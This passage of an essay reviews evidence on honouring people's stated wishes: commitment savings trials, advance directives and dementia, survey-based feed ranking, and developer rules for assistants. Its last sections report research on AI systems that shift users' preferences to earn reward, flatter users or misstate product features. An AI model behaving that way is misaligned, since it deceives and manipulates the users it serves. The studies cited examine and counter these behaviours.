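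Allcott and colleagues fitted an economic model to these results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. If that applied to someone who scrolls for two hours an evening, 37 minutes would be more than they wanted, and they would have chosen the rest anyway. An assistant that responded to "I want to spend less time on my phone" by locking the phone away at seven would go far beyond what most of these users asked for. The estimate depends on the model, but the limits people set for themselves also suggest that they wanted a modest reduction, since they cut back by minutes rather than giving up their phones.

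Choosing in the morning might still be a mistake. For an earlier study, *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott and other colleagues paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks, and participants' reported well-being improved by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. This gives the wish some independent support, but such a small improvement would hardly justify taking away someone's phone against their will.

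### Contracts that people should have refused

People can be right to want to save but wrong to want a commitment that binds them to it. John (2018), in *When Commitment Fails*, worked with another bank on the same Philippine island and offered people a stricter account. Clients set a savings goal, promised to make fixed deposits every week or two, and chose a penalty they would pay to charity if they fell three deposits behind. The bank set a minimum penalty of 150 pesos, about a day's wage, or 250 for larger goals. John offered a smaller group the locked account that Ashraf and colleagues had tested.

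| | Instalment account | Locked account |
|---|---|---|
| People offered the account | 423 | 219 |
| People who accepted | 114 (27%) | 92 (42%) |
| Accepted but made no deposit after the first | 31% | 79% |
| Reached their savings goal | 51 | 5 |
| Average extra savings per person offered | 429 pesos | 148 pesos |

The instalment account was easily the better of the two by average savings. But 63 of the 114 people who opened one defaulted, and 31 of those 63 lost everything they had put in.

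Some of the people who defaulted may have signed a sensible contract and then had bad luck. To test this, John looked at when they stopped depositing. People in the area reported emergencies such as illness or a lost job at a rate of about 2.8% a week, so defaults caused by emergencies should have been spread over the months of saving. Instead, 35 of the 63 defaulters never made a second deposit. Emergencies seem to have contributed to some defaults, but they can't explain why so many people stopped so early.

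John suggests that many clients knew they had a problem with self-control but underestimated it. A client who expects the temptation to spend this week's deposit to be worth 100 pesos would think a 150-peso penalty large enough to keep them saving. If the temptation turns out to be worth 300, they spend the money and pay the penalty too, so they would have been better off with a much larger penalty or none at all. Four out of five clients chose the smallest penalty the bank allowed. People who both made impatient choices in a test and described themselves as easily tempted were less likely to sign, perhaps because they saw that the contract was too weak to keep them saving. These measures of self-knowledge are crude, and conflict within households also seems to have played a part, but the pattern is a reason to be careful about taking requests for restraint at face value, because the people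 who ask for a weak restraint may be the ones who least understand how much they need.

To see whether clients had learned anything, John invited them to sign up for a second round. Of those who had defaulted on the first contract, 71% declined, which is good evidence that many regarded it as a mistake. Some 35% of those who had completed it also declined, but they may have bought what they were saving for and had no further use for the account.

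These results support trusting people's wish to save much more than their wish to be bound. About 41% of people in the control group had bought what they planned to save for by the end of the study, and the offer of an instalment account raised this to about 52%. John calculates that the 51 successful savers could have reimbursed all the penalties and still been better off if reaching the goal was worth more than 223 pesos to each of them, which is 8.2% of their average goal. The account may well have done more good than harm in total, while harming more than half of the people who opened one. The total is of little use to a system that looks after a single person, because the system has to predict whether the account would harm that person.

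Commitment devices often have high failure rates. John lists trials in which 66% of smokers who staked money on quitting failed the nicotine test, and 80% of people who bet on losing weight lost the bet. Someone who fails the test but smokes half as much has still gained something, so failing doesn't prove that signing up was a mistake. In one trial, however, most people who pledged to visit a gym at least once every fourteen days kept their pledge.

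Mariana Carrera, Heather Royer and colleagues raised a more basic doubt in *Who Chooses Commitment?* (2022), which reports an experiment with 1,248 gym members. In some questions, members chose between a guaranteed $80 and $80 paid only if they visited the gym at least a certain number of times in the next four weeks. The conditional offer can only cost them money, so it makes sense mainly for someone who wants to be pushed. Many people took it, and those contracts increased their visits. But about half of those who accepted a contract to exercise more also accepted one that paid $80 only if they went *fewer* than a certain number of times.

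It is hard to see what wish could explain both answers. Some people may have misread the question, and others may have thought the researchers wanted them to accept a challenge. Demand for the contracts fell when the researchers gave participants information that made them more aware of their self-control problems, which fits John's suspicion that people sign because they don't know themselves well. Using an economic model, Carrera and colleagues estimated that offering the contracts left people worse off on the whole.

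The outcome favours neither the wish nor the conduct, but it suggests a way to check a wish. Imagine that out of 100 people, 30 accept any contract, 30 accept only contracts to exercise more, and 40 refuse everything. Sixty people then seem to want a push towards the gym, but acceptance is evidence of that wish for only half of them. Offering everyone a contract to exercise less as well can identify that half. Similarly, if someone tells an assistant that they want more music in their life, it could ask on another day whether they would like more evenings free of commitments. If they agree just as readily, the assistant has learned that they tend to agree to whatever is suggested.

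### Instructions for a time of illness

Doctors use past wishes when patients can no longer decide for themselves. An advance directive is a document that states what treatment a person would want then, for example that nobody should restart their heart if they have advanced cancer. Many people also name someone to decide for them. While patients are still competent to decide, they can generally revoke a directive at any time, even if they spent months deciding on it and changed their mind that morning. The law therefore follows whatever the patient last decided while competent, although the stated-wish model might seem to require ranking considered wishes above recent ones. A doctor or a court judges when the patient is no longer competent.

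Following a patient's earlier wishes serves them well only if those wishes don't change too much between signing a form and falling ill. *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Catherine Auriemma and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 24 studies. In 17 of them, more than 70% of patients gave the same answer about treatment when researchers asked again. Wishes were steadier among people who were already seriously ill than among older people who weren't, so a healthy person who signs a form at a solicitor's office is in the less steady group. Refusals of treatment were generally steadier than requests for it.

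Even 70% leaves many directives out of date, and people may not notice. Stefanie Sharman and colleagues (2008), in *False Memories for End-of-Life Decisions*, asked older adults about their wishes twice, a year apart. When people's wishes had changed, they usually misremembered the new answer as their original one. Someone who believes they have always wanted a feeding tube has no reason to look for the form on which they refused one. This is a practical reason to ask patients again at intervals, without showing them their earlier answers.

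Psychiatric patients sometimes firmly and articulately reject a directive they wrote earlier. People with bipolar disorder can have manic episodes, in which they may sleep very little, spend recklessly and feel certain that nothing is wrong. A self-binding directive, also called a Ulysses contract, lets them record, while well, which signs should count as a relapse and what treatment they want if it happens, even if they object at the time. Dutch law has provided for such directives since 2008. A person might write in March that their doctor should admit them if they sleep for under three hours a night and start making large purchases. In June they buy two grand pianos and say they have never felt better or loved music more. Their behaviour and current statements agree, and the directive is their only statement that such behaviour is a sign of illness.

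Most people with bipolar disorder who have given a view seem to want a self-binding directive to override what they say when unwell. *Reasons for Endorsing or Rejecting Self-Binding Directives in Bipolar Disorder* (Tania Gergel and colleagues, 2021) analysed written answers from 565 people in Britain who said they had a diagnosis of the disorder. Of these, 463 (82%) supported such directives, and most of the supporters gave as their main reason that their thinking became distorted when they were unwell. Another 37 were unsure, and 65 were against. Some opponents thought their judgement during an episode was valid, and others objected that the directives could violate their human rights.

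This is stronger support for a past wish than anything in the savings trials. A person who has been through four manic episodes knows both states from experience, has repeatedly returned to the state in which they wrote the directive, and has seen the bills that followed the episodes. Few people who wish for a career in music know that life nearly as well. However, the respondents had volunteered for an online survey, and they were judging an idea rather than looking back on an admission they had asked for and then fought against.

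Research on ordinary psychiatric admissions gives some indication of how that might feel. William Gardner, Charles Lidz and colleagues (1999), in *Patients' Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization*, interviewed patients on arrival and again some weeks after they left. Of those who had said on arrival that they didn't need to be there, about half later said that they had needed it, and the rest still disagreed. Patients who had felt coerced still felt that way, and they hadn't become grateful for it. None of these patients had written directives, and people who had might view their treatment more favourably. Going by what patients think once they are well, the evidence favours overriding some refusals, and it favours using a directive rather than a doctor's guess to decide which ones.

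### Lives that healthy people say they would refuse

People who write directives while healthy often have to imagine a condition they have never experienced. Gerhart, Koziol-McLain and colleagues (1994), in *Quality of Life Following Spinal Cord Injury*, asked emergency medical staff to imagine surviving a severe spinal cord injury. Only 18% thought they would be glad to be alive, compared with 92% of people with such an injury who said they were glad. The staff knew medicine and had seen more of these injuries than most people, but they had mainly seen patients in the first few hours after injury.

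Many people regard locked-in syndrome as worse still. A patient is fully conscious but almost completely paralysed, and may be able to communicate only by moving their eyes. *A Survey on Self-Assessed Well-Being in a Cohort of Chronic Locked-In Syndrome Patients* (Marie-Aurélie Bruno and colleagues, 2011) analysed answers from 65 members of a French patients' association. Forty-seven said they were happy and 18 unhappy, and those who had been locked in longer tended to be happier.

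If a healthy person had written that they would rather die than live like this, the way most such patients later rate their lives would count against that wish. But the patients in the survey may not be typical. About half of those invited didn't reply, nobody could ask those who had died, and people who join an association may be coping better than those who don't. Patients may also have lowered their standards because so little was open to them. It would be presumptuous to dismiss their answers for that reason, since many had probably also learned that they could live without things they once thought essential.

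Doctors can't assume that a patient who reports a good quality of life wants every possible treatment. In the same survey, 58% said they didn't want doctors to resuscitate them if their heart stopped, although only 7% wanted euthanasia. At least some of the happy patients must therefore have been willing to let their lives end.

For a patient who can still communicate, the remedy is to wait and ask. Someone who demands, a week after a diving accident, that doctors switch off their ventilator imagines paralysis much as the emergency staff do. Their doctors might ask them to wait some months, meet others with the same injury and then decide. That postpones the wish without overruling it, and does little harm if the patient later says the same thing. It may do great harm if the months are agonising, so the patient also has to be able to refuse the delay.

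### Margo and her earlier self

Waiting doesn't help when the person can never again look back on the decision. In 1991 a medical student, Andrew Firlik, described visiting a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom he called Margo. She read mysteries, though her place in the book seemed to jump from day to day. She painted the same picture over and over, enjoyed her peanut butter and jelly sandwiches, and was, he wrote, one of the happiest people he had known.

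The philosopher Ronald Dworkin used Margo as an example in *Life's Dominion* (1993). He supposed that she had signed a document years earlier asking that, if she developed Alzheimer's, doctors not treat any other life-threatening illness. She now gets pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure. Dworkin argued that respect for her autonomy required doctors to withhold them.

Dworkin distinguished between experiential interests and critical interests. We have an experiential interest in things we enjoy while they last, such as a sandwich or a game of cards. We have a critical interest in things that we think make our life as a whole good, such as raising our children well. People can be wrong about their critical interests, and would want to correct the error, because these interests matter to them in a way that a taste for peanut butter doesn't. Margo still has experiential interests,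 but she can no longer think about her life as a whole. So for Dworkin, the only authoritative view of her critical interests is the one she formed before she became ill. If she thought then that ending in dementia would spoil the life she had made, it would still spoil it, even though she is now enjoying herself.

Dworkin also argued that autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives according to their own character and convictions, even when they choose badly. This is why he thought a past decision could keep its authority. Another common view is that we should let people choose because they usually know what is good for them. That view would give little weight to Margo's past or present choices, since she had never had dementia when she signed and can't think clearly now. Dworkin compared her with a Jehovah's Witness who has formally refused blood transfusions, then becomes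 temporarily deranged and begs for one. If doctors gave him the blood, he might recover his reason and be appalled. Dworkin accepted that people might have other reasons, such as compassion, to treat Margo, but he thought they couldn't claim to be respecting her autonomy.

Dworkin's critical interests resemble Parfit's global preferences. But Margo's case is harder than that of Parfit's addict, because she has forgotten what she wanted, while the addict still wishes to be free of the drug. Her case also differs from that of the Jehovah's Witness, who will recover and judge what his doctors did.

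The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that most people probably don't have the kind of considered view of their whole life that Dworkin attributed to them. Many take things as they come, and may sign a form because a lawyer put it with the will. She also thought that people signing such documents rarely know what dementia will be like for them. Margo may have expected years of terror and humiliation, but she is content reading mystery novels. Unlike a competent patient who discovers such a mistake, she can't revoke the document, so it binds her just when it is most likely to be mistaken.

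Dresser's other objection would apply even if Margo had been perfectly informed. On some theories of personal identity, a person survives over time because memories, intentions and character connect their earlier and later selves. If dementia has destroyed most of these connections, the woman who signed the directive may not have had any right to decide for the woman Margo is now. Someone who rejects those theories can still think that a patient who enjoys her life has a strong claim to go on living, whatever she once believed about narrative or dignity. Dresser wants doctors to be guided by the interests Margo has now.

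The research on disability supports Dresser's point about ignorance, but only for some directives. If Margo signed because she expected to be miserable, her contentment shows that she was wrong, and following the directive would mean acting on a mistaken prediction. But she may have signed because she didn't want her grandchildren to remember her that way, or her savings to be spent on years of care, and her contentment doesn't refute those reasons. Dworkin's argument is strongest for directives signed for reasons like these, but the usual printed form has no question about why the person is signing.

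Agnieszka Jaworska questioned the division they both relied on. In *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), she argued that many people with Alzheimer's disease can still value things, not merely want them, long after they lose the ability to plan or remember their life as a whole. A woman who can't follow a conversation may insist on helping to lay the table because she thinks a person ought to be useful. On this view, her conduct is evidence of convictions she holds now, and carers should look for such evidence before they consult her records.

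In 2016 a Dutch doctor ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with advanced dementia, acting on a written request for euthanasia that she had made while competent. Since then she had sometimes said she wanted to die and at other times that she didn't. The doctor put a sedative in her coffee without telling her, and when she moved as if to get up during the procedure, her family held her down. A court acquitted the doctor in 2019, and in 2020 the Dutch Supreme Court ruled that doctors may act on such a request even when the patient can no longer confirm it.

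No later judgment could show whether that was right. People who still have the choice can at least make the document less ambiguous by writing down the reasons for their wishes and whether it should still apply if they turn out to be happy.

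## AI systems and feeds that follow what users say they want

Social media feeds usually let users say what they want only by tapping "not interested" or answering a one-question survey, whereas someone who writes a medical directive can add their reasons. Companies still use these responses to correct what they infer from clicks when ranking posts, and they can test the results on millions of people.

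A feed usually ranks posts by a weighted sum of predictions about the user. Suppose a system scores each video by the probability that the user will click on it, plus *w* times the probability that they would call it worth their time. A piano lesson has a 10% chance of a click and an 80% chance of being called worthwhile. For a clip of a celebrity quarrel, the figures are 50% and 30%. The lesson ranks above the clip only if *w* is greater than 0.8. With any finite weight, a higher chance of a click can still lift a video above one that the user is slightly more likely to call worthwhile. A system that gave strict priority to what users say would rank videos by the chance of being called worthwhile and use the chance of a click only to break ties.

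That answer is a prediction because most people never take a survey about a given video. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop with people from seven large platforms. One platform put the typical correlation between predicted and real answers at about 0.2. If both follow bell curves, the video with the better predicted answer would get the better real answer in about 56% of pairs. A feed that ranked by these predictions alone would mostly be following the platform's guesses about what users would say.

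### One button as an anchor

In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) used a statement that Twitter users rarely make, pressing "See less often", to estimate how well more common behaviour shows what users value. They studied notifications that recommended tweets, and assumed that nobody pressed "See less often" on a notification they valued. They called this signal the anchor. Other signals, such as clicks, replies and time spent on the tweet, might or might not mean that the user valued it.

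This applies the stated-wish model to single items instead of a whole life. The method follows the lenient reading and adds a way to decide how much each kind of behaviour counts.

In a simplified version of the calculation, suppose users value half of their notifications and press the button on 2% of all notifications. Since they never press it on a notification they value, they must press it on 4% of the rest. If they press it on only 0.4% of the notifications they retweet, then a tenth of the retweeted ones are unwanted, and there is a 90% chance that a user valued a notification they retweeted.

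The same reasoning can give impossible results for clicks. If users press the button on 5% of the notifications they click, it implies that 125% of clicked notifications are unwanted. Milli and colleagues' simplest model had this problem, and gave negative probabilities for almost every kind of behaviour. A better model accounted for people having to open a tweet before replying to it, but it still made most behaviour look like evidence against value, because people often click on a notification to see what it is before deciding that they want fewer like it. The results became sensible once the model let the chance of pressing the button depend on whether the user had clicked or opened the notification.

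| What the user did | Inferred chance they valued it, without this link | With this link |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked | 32% | 65% |
| Watched a video | 25% | 77% |
| Followed a link | 32% | 84% |
| Replied | 57% | 93% |

Getting these numbers from the anchor requires further assumptions. To estimate how often people click on things they don't value, the researchers compared notifications chosen by Twitter's algorithm with others that Twitter had sent at random. They assumed that users valued half of the first group and none of the second. Suppose users click on 14% of the chosen notifications and 8% of the random ones. Under these assumptions, they click on 8% of the notifications they don't value and 20% of those they do, so a chosen notification that they click on has a 71% chance of being one they value. If users in fact valued a fifth of the random notifications, the same click rates would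 imply an 86% chance. How strongly a click indicates value therefore depends on a guess about the random notifications, which can't be checked using the button. The researchers describe this step as a rough estimate to use with care.

The anchor may also be less reliable than the researchers assumed. Someone might press "See less often" because a friend tweets twenty times a day, even if the tweets are good. The researchers rejected the "favourite" button as an anchor for a similar reason, since people also use it to bookmark a tweet or end a conversation.

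Replies are the most doubtful entry in the table. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked American users of X about their basic values, such as tradition or caring for others, and used a language model to label the values that posts expressed. Posts that people favourited or reposted tended to match their own values, with average rank correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. For posts they replied to, the correlation was 0.06 among Republicans and −0.07 among Democrats, though these two figures are rough because the sample included only about 65 replies. They still suggest that the anchor could miss people who reply in order to argue. Such a person may not want to see less of their opponent, and so may never press the button, even if they would say on Sunday morning that the arguments were a waste of time.

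### What people would ideally read

*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023) tested the effects of basing recommendations on people's ideals. The researchers first showed 898 people 52 social media posts linking to news articles. Participants rated how much they *actually* wanted to read each article and how much they would *ideally* want to. The researchers used these ratings to train one model to predict actual preferences and another to predict ideal ones.

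In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants reacted to 42 of the posts. The system then recommended one of the other ten articles, chosen by the first model, by the second or at random. Participants could say whether they would choose the recommended article, but all had to read it, so the later ratings didn't come only from people who had wanted it. Both models did better than chance on every measure. The main comparison covers the 2,504 participants for whom the two models' choices differed.

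| | Article matched to actual preferences | Article matched to ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read it | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it (out of 7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

The ideal model was more likely to suggest tips on personal finance, and the other model a scandal about somebody's paternity. People enjoyed the other model's articles more but thought the ideal model's had done them more good. The experiment can't show whether enjoyment or perceived benefit should count for more. Participants who have just read about pensions may also feel they ought to say it was worthwhile.

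Both models learned from survey answers, one to a question that used "actually" and the other to a question that used "ideally", so the experiment doesn't compare what people say with what they do. It shows that the wording of a question can change what a system recommends. A system that asks "Would you like to watch this?" might show the phone's owner a celebrity quarrel, while one that asks "Would you ideally like to watch this?" might show a piano lesson. Each participant also read only one article, and someone who got a worthy article every evening for a year might stop opening the app.

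### A feed made of posts people say they want

University researchers have also audited Twitter's engagement ranking. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Smitha Milli, Micah Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 users in February 2023. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each user, and also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that user followed. Participants saw all the tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

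Overall, users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices to the most recent tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations, so their behaviour was not a bad guide to what they said they wanted. The exception was political tweets, where they rated the algorithm's choices 0.18 standard deviations lower than the recent ones. The algorithm's selection also contained more anger and more hostility towards political opponents, and it left readers feeling worse about them.

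Milli and colleagues then simulated a third feed. They scored each tweet 1, 0 or −1 according to whether the participant had said "yes", "indifferent" or "no", and kept the ten with the highest scores. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's. But almost all the improvement came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the algorithm's feed.

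Each participant had only about twenty tweets to choose from, half of them picked to attract engagement. People might have welcomed polite tweets from their opponents if any had been included. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the feed contained far fewer attacks on the other side and no longer included extra tweets from the reader's own side.

The result also shows how people's judgements about single items can differ from what they want from life. A person may sincerely want to understand people who disagree with them and still answer "no" to each tweet by such a person. A system that only added up the answers would never detect this wish. The same could happen to someone who wants to learn the piano but says "no" to every video of scales.

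Epstein and colleagues came closer to people's larger aims by asking about basic values. In 2024, posts from accounts their 715 participants followed broadly matched the participants' values (average correlation 0.30), but the posts that X's algorithm promoted from those accounts did not (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), whose correlation was slightly positive in a replication.

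The researchers suspect that replies are partly to blame. According to code that Twitter published in 2023, its algorithm could give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted favourite. Users who argue with posts they dislike may therefore see more of them, and then argue with those too. The researchers haven't tested this directly. People can also value something without wanting to read about it. For example, someone who cares deeply about their family may open X to read about football.

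### Surveys in commercial ranking

Platforms already give some weight to what users say. Five of the seven platforms at the 2024 workshop were using surveys about individual posts in their rankings. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes one such system for short videos. A random sample of users see the question "To what extent does this video match your interests?" and answer on a scale from 1 to 5. Meta trains a model to predict these answers and applies the predictions to all users.

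When Meta's earlier rules identified a video as a true interest, they were right 48.3% of the time, compared with 63.2% for the new model. In a test with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%. The predicted answer gives a video what Meta calls a "modest boost", so clicks and watching time still determine much of the ranking.

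Companies also tend to judge surveys by behaviour. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) reports a seven-day test on another short-video platform and counts longer watching and more time in the app among the signs of success. *Retentive Relevance* (2025) describes a survey measure that its designers linked to whether users come back. This makes sense for a company, but if people wanted to spend less time on their phones, as many of those who set daily limits in Allcott and colleagues' experiment did, a survey that helped them do so would look like a failure by these measures.

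Retention is at least a better measure than clicks. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment in which Facebook ranked some users' feeds using fewer measures of quality. After a month these users were more active than others, viewing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active. People seem to have eventually turned away from material they clicked on at first. Still, someone can return to an app every day for ten years and wish they didn't.

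The company also chooses how the survey is worded, so even a feed that follows users' answers faithfully depends on the company's choice of question. Participants in the workshop reported that "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" could get quite different answers. They also noted that a platform can test questions until it finds an innocuous one that justifies a change it already wants to make.

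Little evidence so far suggests that better ranking improves people's lives as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues report that even large changes to a feed typically shift measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. Effects that small are very hard to detect, and a feed may have only a minor influence on how well someone's life goes.

### Asking for a feed in words

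Language models let users describe what they want. *CTRL-Rec* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that accepts requests such as one for respectful posts from a different point of view. A language model simulates whether a user who made a given request would approve of a given item. A smaller, faster model learns to imitate these judgements, and the recommender combines its output with the usual predictions. In a study with 19 users of the film site Letterboxd, the system increased users' satisfaction and sense of control without reducing engagement. Such a request can express a wish to understand one's opponents, which ratings of single tweets would miss.

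Commercial versions followed quickly. In February 2026, Meta's app Threads launched a feature called Dear Algo. A user publishes a post such as "Dear Algo, show me more posts about podcasts", and the feed changes for three days (The Indian Express, *No more menu diving*). According to Dmytro Syzov's Ukrainian overview *The Next Step in the Evolution of Social Networks* (2026), Threads added private requests in June, lasting one, three or seven days. Instagram extended its own tool to its main feed the same month, though Bell (2026) noted in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now* that users couldn't ask it for more posts from the accounts they follow.

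A three-day request suits someone who wants to avoid spoilers for a television series, but someone who wants music in their life would have to renew it about 120 times a year. Social Media Today's *Threads Expands Manual Algorithm Control Option* suggests that Meta would probably prefer people to keep relying on its own recommendations.

Instagram's tool comes much closer to the stated-wish model. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes the system Meta built for it. A language model lists a user's apparent interests in plain words, and the user can add or remove entries. These edits override anything the system later infers from behaviour, and they last until the user changes them. If someone removes reality TV from the list, watching it for a week won't put it back.

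When 393 users checked the interests the system had inferred for them, they rated about 88.5% as accurate. Of the interests they rejected, 41% came from things they had watched without interest, and 29% had been passing interests. Such errors are hard to detect from viewing data alone.

Adding an interest changes the feed. On average, users received a matching video the same day for 79.6% of the interests they added. Some of those videos would have appeared anyway, but in a randomised test, switching off everything that acts on added interests lowered same-day delivery by 33.5 percentage points. For 82.6% of eligible users with an added interest, at least 5% of recommendations came from those interests.

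People liked 11.55% of the recommendations that matched an interest they had added, compared with 9.90% of their other recommendations. But they spent 10% less time on each matching video and skipped slightly more of them. As with ideal preferences, people approved more of what they were shown but were less drawn to it. These are Meta's own measurements, and Guo and colleagues didn't assign the two groups of videos at random, so people may have spent less time on painting videos, for example, simply because those videos are shorter.

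A more basic limitation is that the list contains only topics to watch. Someone who wants to play the piano can add "piano" and spend another evening on the phone, watching excellent videos of other people playing it. The system would have followed their words, but to act on what they meant, it might have to show them one lesson and then nothing for an hour so they can practise.

Most people may never use these tools. Most platforms at the 2024 workshop said that only a few percent of users touched their ranking controls, apart from choosing whom to follow. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, 0.72% of people hid like counts on posts when they had to opt in, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default. As with pension plans, leaving a setting alone reveals little about what someone wants.

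Many users already try to instruct a feed through what they click. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) shows that people change their behaviour to influence later recommendations. Someone might skip a funny clip because they don't want fifty more. A system that treats the skip as dislike will show them fewer such clips, as they hoped, but it will be wrong about their taste. If people could tell the system what they want to see, they might feel freer to watch the clip, and their behaviour would become better evidence of what they enjoy.

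### What developers tell their assistants

Conversational assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT can ask people directly about their aims, and their developers have published rules on how to treat the answers. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, the model should consider a user's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, without being paternalistic. Relying on Claude is acceptable if the user would endorse doing so on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, so it is fine for Claude to write it for them. If they have said that they want to improve their skills, Claude should take that into account.

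This standard relies on an idealised wish, which is what the person would endorse if they thought about it. What they have said is the best evidence of that, and Anthropic also asks Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. Suppose someone who wants to learn to compose asks for a finished song. On reflection they might prefer a lesson, or they might need the song for a birthday party in an hour. Claude would have to ask or guess, and a wrong guess would replace the person's present wish with one they don't have.

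OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, stays closer to what users actually want. It describes the assistant as a tool for empowering users, and OpenAI wants the assistant to look for the intention behind an instruction rather than just follow the literal wording. The assistant may not steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, including by selectively emphasising or omitting facts. But OpenAI doesn't defer to users in everything, and discourages the assistant from fostering isolation or emotional reliance, even in people who think of it as a companion.

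The two approaches probably lead to similar help in ordinary conversations. They differ most when someone clearly wants to rely on the AI in a way that the developer thinks they would regret. In those cases, neither company goes only by what the user says they want.

### Gaining approval by changing the wish

Unlike a pension plan, a feed or an AI assistant can influence what users say they want. If its designers reward it for satisfying those stated wants, it can earn more reward by getting users to ask for things that are easier to provide.

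Suppose a system earns a point whenever a user says they are satisfied with an evening's videos. The user wants to learn the piano, and good lessons satisfy them on 60% of evenings. Celebrity clips satisfy them on only 30% of evenings at first, but after 20 evenings of clips they start to ask for them, and from then on clips satisfy them on 90% of evenings. Over 100 evenings, the lessons earn 60 points and the clips earn 78 (6 in the first 20 evenings and 72 in the other 80). A system that plans ahead will choose the clips, and after the first 20 evenings it will be giving the user what they say they want.

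Scoring every evening by the user's original wish would remove this incentive, because the clips would then earn only 30 points. But if the 20 evenings had instead introduced the user to jazz, which they came to love, the numbers could be the same, and the system would avoid jazz for the same reason. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Micah Carroll and colleagues, 2024) compared eight ways of defining what a system should aim for when its actions can change what people want. Each either rewarded some undesirable influence or made the system too cautious. There may be no general rule that allows the jazz and forbids the clips without a judgement about which changes are good.

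Some researchers have tried to keep recommendations from changing users' preferences. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) presents a mathematical model in which aggressive recommendation leads users to prefer an ever narrower set of items. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) gives an algorithm that mixes its recommendations to keep a user's preferences roughly where they began. Its regret, measured against those initial preferences, grows only with the logarithm of time, so the main term would be only twice as large after a million recommendations as after a thousand. The method requires knowing the user's initial preferences and having enough variety in the available content. Both results concern simulated or idealised users, and real tastes also change for reasons unrelated to a feed.

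Conversation gives a system more ways to influence people. Language models that learn from users' approval can learn to flatter or mislead them. This makes Wei Dai's wish to be free from manipulation look more sensible, even if it was second best. But his two-stage proposal protects only a person's first statement of what they want, and people who talk to an assistant every day express most of their wishes after it has already influenced them.

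*Who's in Charge?* (2026), by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, used automated classifiers to search about 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the assistant might be distorting a user's beliefs, judgements or actions. Severe cases were rare, at fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But users tended to rate conversations with the potential for distortion more highly than others. An assistant could therefore get a good rating at the time for writing someone's messages to their partner or telling them which friends to drop.

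The study didn't follow these people outside the conversations, so it can't show how many were worse off. Some may have wanted exactly that kind of help. But the ratings show that designers can't identify which conversations to worry about from users' approval in the moment.

### Asking again after the outcome

One remedy is to collect the rating later. Kaiqu Liang and colleagues (2025) tried this in *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation). In their main example, an assistant advises a customer on what to buy. A customer who rates the advice straight after the conversation is rating a forecast of how the purchase will turn out, so the assistant can improve the rating by making the forecast rosier. It might say or imply that a television has a feature it lacks, which the customer discovers only when the television arrives.

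The researchers trained some assistants on immediate ratings and others on ratings given after simulated customers had learned the outcome. With immediate ratings, the customers' satisfaction rose while the advice became less useful to them. Assistants trained with hindsight gave more truthful advice and, in a later experiment, were better at helping real people reach their goals. A language model simulated the outcomes and ratings used in training, so nobody had to wait for real outcomes.

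*Who's in Charge?* partly supports this with data from real users. Ratings were lower than usual when a conversation contained signs, such as expressions of regret, that someone had acted on distorted advice or judgements. Ratings stayed high when someone seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it. Hindsight helps only after people discover what went wrong, so it doesn't help while they still believe the falsehood.

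It works well for the television because the customer wanted a feature and can check whether it is there. Someone who takes an assistant's advice to give up the piano has no similar check. They may miss it for a month and then stop thinking about it, just as Gilbert and colleagues' voters came to view the governor they had voted against more favourably. Ten years later they might give the advice the highest rating, but they might have rated the opposite advice just as highly.
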